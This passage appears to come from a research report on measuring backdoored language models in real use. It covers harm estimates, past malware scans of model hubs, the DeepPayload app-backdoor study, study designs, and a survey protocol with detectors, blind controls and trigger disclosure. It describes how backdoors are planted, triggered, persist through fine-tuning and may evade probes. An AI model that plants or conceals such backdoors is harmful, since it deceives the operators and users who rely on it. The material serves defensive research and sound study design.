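Backdoors are harder to discover in downloaded models. If the same 10 million daily queries went to copies of the model at 10,000 organisations, each sending 1,000 queries a day, there would still be five accidental activations a day in total, but each organisation would see one only about every five and a half years. A single activation would look like any other mistake. Only someone who collected reports from many of these organisations, and knew that they were running the same model, could connect the activations.

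## What a field study would measure and how

A study of backdoors in real use has to measure how many models are backdoored, how many people run them, whether the backdoors persist, how often triggers appear and what damage they cause. Much of this information belongs to companies with no duty to share it, so what researchers choose to measure determines which companies they have to persuade.

### Eight quantities

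| Quantity | Unit | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of models, or of downloads, with a planted backdoor | Weights and download counts | Hubs for open models; developers for closed ones |
| Users reached | Organisations or people running the model | Records of installations | Cloud companies and the users themselves |
| Persistence | Share of later versions in which the trigger still works | A working trigger and the fine-tuned, compressed or merged copies | Hubs for published copies; companies for private ones |
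| Exposure | Triggered inputs per million inputs | Complete inputs, including system prompts and files that an agent reads | Operators |
| Activation rate | Share of triggered inputs on which the deployed system carries out the target behaviour | A test copy of the whole system | Operators |
| Harm per activation | Dollars, stolen records, lost working hours or injuries | Incident investigations | Victims, insurers and investigators |
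| Time to discovery | Days from release to identification | Upload date and date of the finding | Hubs and whoever found the backdoor |
| Evidence of intent | Likelihood ratio | Training data, checkpoints and upload records | Developers and hubs |

The activation rate is an attack success rate for the complete product, with its filters and permissions in place. For one backdoored model, the expected harm before anyone discovers the backdoor is roughly

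$$H = D \times s \times q \times e \times a \times h \times T,$$

where $D$ is the number of organisations running a copy, $s$ the share of copies in which the backdoor still works, $q$ the number of inputs per copy per year, $e$ the exposure, $a$ the activation rate, $h$ the harm per activation and $T$ the time to discovery in years.

Suppose 2,000 organisations run a model and the backdoor survives in 60% of the copies. Each copy receives 100,000 inputs a year, one input in a million contains the trigger, and half of those activate the backdoor at a cost of $10,000 each. If someone finds the backdoor after six months, the expected harm is $300,000. But if the share of inputs containing the trigger could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, the expected harm could range from $3 million to $3,000. Measuring the attack success rate more precisely would not reduce that uncertainty.

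Download counts are easy to get because hubs publish them, but they may overstate how many people use a model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe malware posing as a small language model that they found within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Many of those downloads were probably automated, since 126 people are unlikely to have chosen a brand new model in that time.

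An operator might be able to count activations without knowing the trigger. Matsuoka cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a probe ranked a random triggered input above a random clean one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe could still raise thousands of false alarms over millions of ordinary inputs. It may also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade it.

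A backdoor that nobody has found has no discovery date, so the average time to discovery across known cases will be too short, perhaps by years.

The likelihood ratio for intent is the probability of the evidence if someone planted the backdoor, divided by its probability if the backdoor arose by accident. If accidental triggers are 100 times as common as planted ones in the models under study, evidence with a ratio of 20 still leaves an accident five times as likely as an attack. Investigators will rarely have good numbers, but estimating even a rough ratio requires them to consider how often a model without a planted backdoor would produce equally suspicious evidence.

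### What searches for malicious files have counted

Researchers have already searched model hubs for malicious model files. These searches are a useful precedent, although malicious files are much easier to confirm than backdoors because a person can read the harmful code.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) listed 555,755 Hugging Face repositories in March 2024 and studied the 4,023 with the most downloads. They give this sample a 2% margin of error, but that margin applies only to random samples, and they chose these repositories by popularity. Of the 22,834 model files they found, 59% used formats they considered unsafe.

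To look for actual attacks, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in isolated containers and recorded calls to the operating system. Their tracer flagged 86 files, and 14 of these proved malicious when checked by hand. Nine of the 14 gave an outsider control of the machine. The other five did little more than open a web browser or print "pwnd!". The team also inspected a random 383 models, found no malicious ones, and concluded that the tracer had missed nothing. But a clean sample of that size is compatible with up to about 0.8% of the models being malicious, or roughly 100 missed cases.

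Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, searched almost all of Hugging Face. They worked with the financial technology company Ant Group, which kept its own mirror of the hub, and examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes. Their software analyzed the files without running them, looking for suspicious combinations such as code that reads system information and then sends it to a remote server. A first filter found about 4,000 uses of risky functions in models, nearly all of them uses of one function that the researchers never saw anyone abuse. They reported 91 malicious models, about 1 in 7,800, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, one of which stole passwords from the Chrome browser.

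Their categories include researchers' proofs of concept, so the 91 are not all attacks. They also report more malicious uploads in early 2024 than before. Their search covered only existing files and would have missed any the hub had already removed, which may explain part of the rise. The code in ten of the models, all from one user, closely resembles code that Casey and colleagues found in nine files, so the two studies may have counted some of the same uploads.

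Some models also come with Python code that runs when the model is loaded, if the user allows it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, searched five hubs for such code. They found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), 6,165 repositories on OpenCSG, 3,193 on ModelScope, and all 42 on two small hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. They then traced function calls from the files that load a model and found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading.

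Malware signatures matched something in 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a signature that identifies a 3D drawing format. Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of embedded malware. They also found that OpenCSG gained 3,863 repositories with custom code in a single month after it introduced a tool for copying repositories from other sites, so a count that combines hubs could include the same model twice.

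Ali and Case ran the most recent search, covering 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their scanner loads and runs each model while recording what the model does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but Ali and Case count only two as real-world malware. Many of the rest have names such as "joblib-scanner-bypass-poc", where "poc" stands for proof of concept. That model had 192 downloads when the scanner found it, more than the two real-world malware models combined.

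Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models to see what their own scanner had missed. The four scanners flagged 565 models, and manual checks confirmed eight as malicious. Ali and Case's scanner had found five of the eight.

| Search | Models or repositories examined | Alarms | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 | 86 | 14 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 | About 4,000 uses of risky functions | 91 |
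| Siddiq and colleagues, signatures on Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,562 | No clear case |
| Ali and Case, own scanner | 145,000 | Not comparable | 41, including 2 real attacks |
| Ali and Case, four other scanners | 10,000 | 565 | 8 |

A survey's results can depend heavily on what counts as an alarm. *4M Models Scanned* (2025), by the security company Protect AI, reports "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, but the company's scanner flags any ability to run code, whatever the intent. A survey of backdoors should therefore report alarms, confirmed triggers and confirmed attacks separately. If backdoors follow the same pattern as malicious files, researchers will have made many of the first confirmed ones.

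### Apps whose models an attacker could replace

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) surveyed Android apps in *DeepPayload* to measure how many were open to a backdoor. They collected 43,507 mostly popular apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. They then tried to add a backdoor to each model automatically, by attaching a small network that detects a trigger in the camera image and overrides the model's answer.

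The attack worked on 54 of the 116 apps, meaning that the altered app still ran normally. Of these, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads, including payment and parental control apps. In one demonstration, a traffic sign app classified a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a "no stopping" sign.

The researchers put all 54 backdoors in their own copies of the apps. An attacker would still have to get an altered app onto somebody's phone, and the researchers didn't look for anyone who had done so. The 54 is also an imprecise count of vulnerable apps, because 28 of the 62 failures happened when the researchers' tool couldn't handle the model, and a more patient attacker could probably fix that. The other 34 failures were due to a check that stops altered apps from running.

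To count infections, researchers could collect copies of apps from unofficial app stores and check whether the models inside match the developers' originals. A mismatch might only mean that the copy is an old version, but it would be a much better reason to investigate than knowing that someone could have replaced the model.

### Five possible designs

No single design can measure all eight quantities.

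| Design | What it can establish | Main bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census of a model hub | An upper limit on prevalence, or confirmed cases | Misses closed models and unfamiliar kinds of backdoor | Computing time and reviewing false alarms |
| Following disclosed research triggers | Persistence in models that other people have modified | Harmless triggers may survive better or worse than an attacker's | Low, mostly short tests on public models |
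| Searching conversation logs | Exposure to a known trigger | People who share conversations are unusual, and chat logs omit most agent activity | Low for public logs, high for private ones |
| Tracing documents in open training corpora | Whether someone published poisoned text, where and when | Misses closed corpora and poison that varies its wording | Storage, searching and some small training runs |
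| Confidential incident registry | Harm, time to discovery and unpublished cases | Victims who notice nothing can't report it | Permanent staff and legal protection |

**A census** is the only design that could find backdoors nobody suspects, but it would take far more computing time than the malware searches. Ali and Case's malware scanner takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model and can scan about 4,856 models a day on one machine. If a backdoor scanner needed half an hour on a graphics processor for each language model, scanning 34,000 models would keep one processor busy for almost two years. Consent to download the files isn't a serious obstacle because they are public. But a false accusation could badly damage a small developer, so researchers should name a model only after they have confirmed the backdoor and contacted the people responsible.

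**Following disclosed triggers** could start immediately. Gaperon is a better candidate than Apertus, whose trigger doesn't seem to work. Researchers would list every public model derived from Gaperon, record how its maker changed it, and test it with the real Latin phrases and with invented phrases of the same length. Without the invented phrases, a model that often drifts into French would appear to have kept its backdoor. The triggers are harmless and already public, so the ethical problems are small. The main weakness is that people may publish few derived models, and one enthusiast could make most of them. The study would also miss private copies inside companies.

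**Conversation logs** are useful only once researchers know the trigger. They could then search for it in public logs such as WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of a chatbot. If a trigger never appears in a million independent inputs, its true rate is probably below about three in a million, which could still mean 30 accidental triggers a day on a service with ten million daily inputs. Private logs are larger and more relevant, but people who typed medical or legal questions into a chatbot did not agree to let outside researchers read them. The operator could run the search itself and release only the number of matches. Users should still know that their conversations may be used this way, and researchers would have to trust the operator's count.

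**Training corpora** contain evidence from before the model existed. A program could search for strings that are rare on the web as a whole but appear in a few hundred documents, always followed by the same kind of odd text. The search would also find a lot of spam, cookie notices and software licences. To test whether a suspicious group of documents could plant a backdoor, researchers could train two small models, one with the documents and one without. Small models can be informative about larger ones here, because in the experiments by Souly and colleagues the number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model. This work carries ethical risks, because the corpora contain personal information and publishing a successful set of documents would show other attackers how to plant a backdoor.

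**A registry** is the only realistic way to learn about harm. Companies would report incidents in confidence, much as pilots report near misses to NASA. Each report would need the exact version of the model, the full input and output, and the permissions the system had, because without them nobody can tell a backdoor from a prompt injection. Companies should also report when they have seen no incidents, or nobody will know how many companies the cases were drawn from. Confidentiality becomes a difficult ethical problem when a report reveals a backdoor in a model that thousands of other people use. The registry would have to warn them, so its rules should say from the beginning that it may name the model but not the victim.

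Following disclosed triggers gives the most information for the least money, but it provides no information about attackers. A census is the best first step for finding out whether planted backdoors exist in popular models, and researchers could base much of its design on the malware searches.

### A survey of popular language models

To estimate what share of language model downloads on Hugging Face go to models with planted backdoors, a team would first fix a date and list every public language model with more than 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold to study file formats and found 10,023 repositories created in a single year. The team should save a copy and a cryptographic fingerprint of each file it examines, in case an uploader replaces the file during the study.

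**Sampling.** Downloads are spread very unevenly across models, so the team scans every model that accounts for more than 1/3,000 of all downloads and reports these results separately. It then draws 3,000 of the remaining models without repeats, with each model's chance of selection proportional to its downloads. Without the separate group, a single missed backdoor in a very popular model could make the whole estimate wrong.

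The threshold also excludes new uploads with few downloads, which is where an unknown attacker would start. When Ali and Case found their two pieces of real malware, one had 108 downloads and the other had none. The team should therefore add a smaller random sample of new uploads and exclude those results from the estimate for popular models.

**Detectors.** Adding a second detector helps only if it relies on different evidence from the first. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Even chains that began with a joke request or a coffee recipe could produce a trigger. The method found backdoors in five of six models, although only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to one. If every model had the same 19.2% chance per prompt, 20 independent prompts would find a backdoor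 about 98.6% of the time, so the failure on the sixth model suggests that some backdoors are much harder to find this way.

This method would pair poorly with Microsoft's scanner, because both depend on the model generating text close to its own trigger. The imitation method of Haselhorst and colleagues would pair better, but the team would first have to choose a cut-off for that method's rankings, using models outside the survey.

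With two detectors, the team can also estimate how many backdoors both of them missed. If the first finds $n_1$ confirmed backdoors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two detectors find 12 and 10 backdoors, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. The team has found 16, so about four remain hidden. This estimate assumes that finding a backdoor with one detector doesn't make the other more likely to find it. But both will probably catch the clumsy backdoors and miss the subtle ones, which would make the estimate too low.

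**Blind controls.** To measure the detectors' error rates under realistic conditions, a separate group adds its own models to the sample without telling the people who run the scans. It might add 300 clean models and 200 backdoored ones, 50 for each of four ways of planting a backdoor. If a detector finds 40 of the 50 backdoors planted in one of these ways, its true detection rate for similar backdoors is probably between 67% and 89%.

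The clean controls should resemble the backdoored ones in everything except the backdoor. Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising how the researchers train models. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of backdoors in add-ons for image generators, used 120 clean add-ons for each applicable kind of attack, trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones. Tanveer also recommends including legitimate adaptations and fixing the number of queries a detector may use. The controls must stay on the team's own computers, because uploading backdoored models to a public hub to see whether anyone notices would mean experimenting on users without their consent.

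**Manual confirmation.** Searches for malicious files suggest that much of the work will be checking flagged models by hand. Qin and colleagues found that a scanner used by Hugging Face flagged 177 of 706 harmless model files, including all 21 that the hub had labelled "unsafe".

For each alarm, the team runs the suspected trigger on perhaps 200 new prompts and compares the results with 200 prompts containing a harmless string of the same length. It has to write down the target behaviour beforehand, because if it decides what counts as strange after seeing the outputs, it will find something in almost any model. A second laboratory then repeats the test offline, with a clean prompt template, before the team counts the model as backdoored.

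**Intent.** Two investigators separately assess whether someone planted the trigger, using the model's training data and upload history, and any related models. To check their judgement, the team can also give them accidental triggers from its clean models and planted ones from its backdoored models, and measure how often they call an accident an attack. If they mislabel 3 of 10 accidental triggers, their verdicts on other people's models deserve little weight. The team should keep unclear cases in a separate category.

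**Disclosure.** The team saves the evidence and tells the hub's security staff before contacting the uploader, who might be dishonest and could delete the account. The team still contacts the uploader, because an honest one deserves a chance to explain. If the model is a modified copy, the team should also tell the original developer.

Reporting a malicious model doesn't guarantee its removal. Ali and Case reported the malware they had found to Hugging Face, which removed one of the two original samples within two days. The second was still online in September 2026, as were 28 of the other 39 malicious models. A backdoor report will need to be more persuasive than a malware report, so it should include the trigger and a short program that reproduces the behaviour.

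The public report should normally leave out the exact trigger. Removing a model from a hub doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and a published trigger would let anyone attack those copies. The team could privately give the trigger to operators, who need it to search their logs. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the trigger combined with a long random number, then reveal the trigger and the number later to prove what it had found. The random number prevents people from recovering a short trigger by guessing. Secrecy matters less if the trigger is a date, since a stranger can't usually change the date that a company's system gives its model.

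The team should decide before the first scan how it will report a null result. It should not count a model as clean if the model failed to load or a detector couldn't handle it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled two test files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. The team should also report unresolved alarms, with a second upper limit calculated as if all of them were real.

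The limit also depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose the team scans all 3,000 sampled models and confirms no backdoors, and that in the blind controls it detects 80% of backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data but only 10% of those from edited weights. It could then report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 800 downloads in the sampled group go to models with backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data. For edited weights, it could only report that the share is below about 1 in 100.
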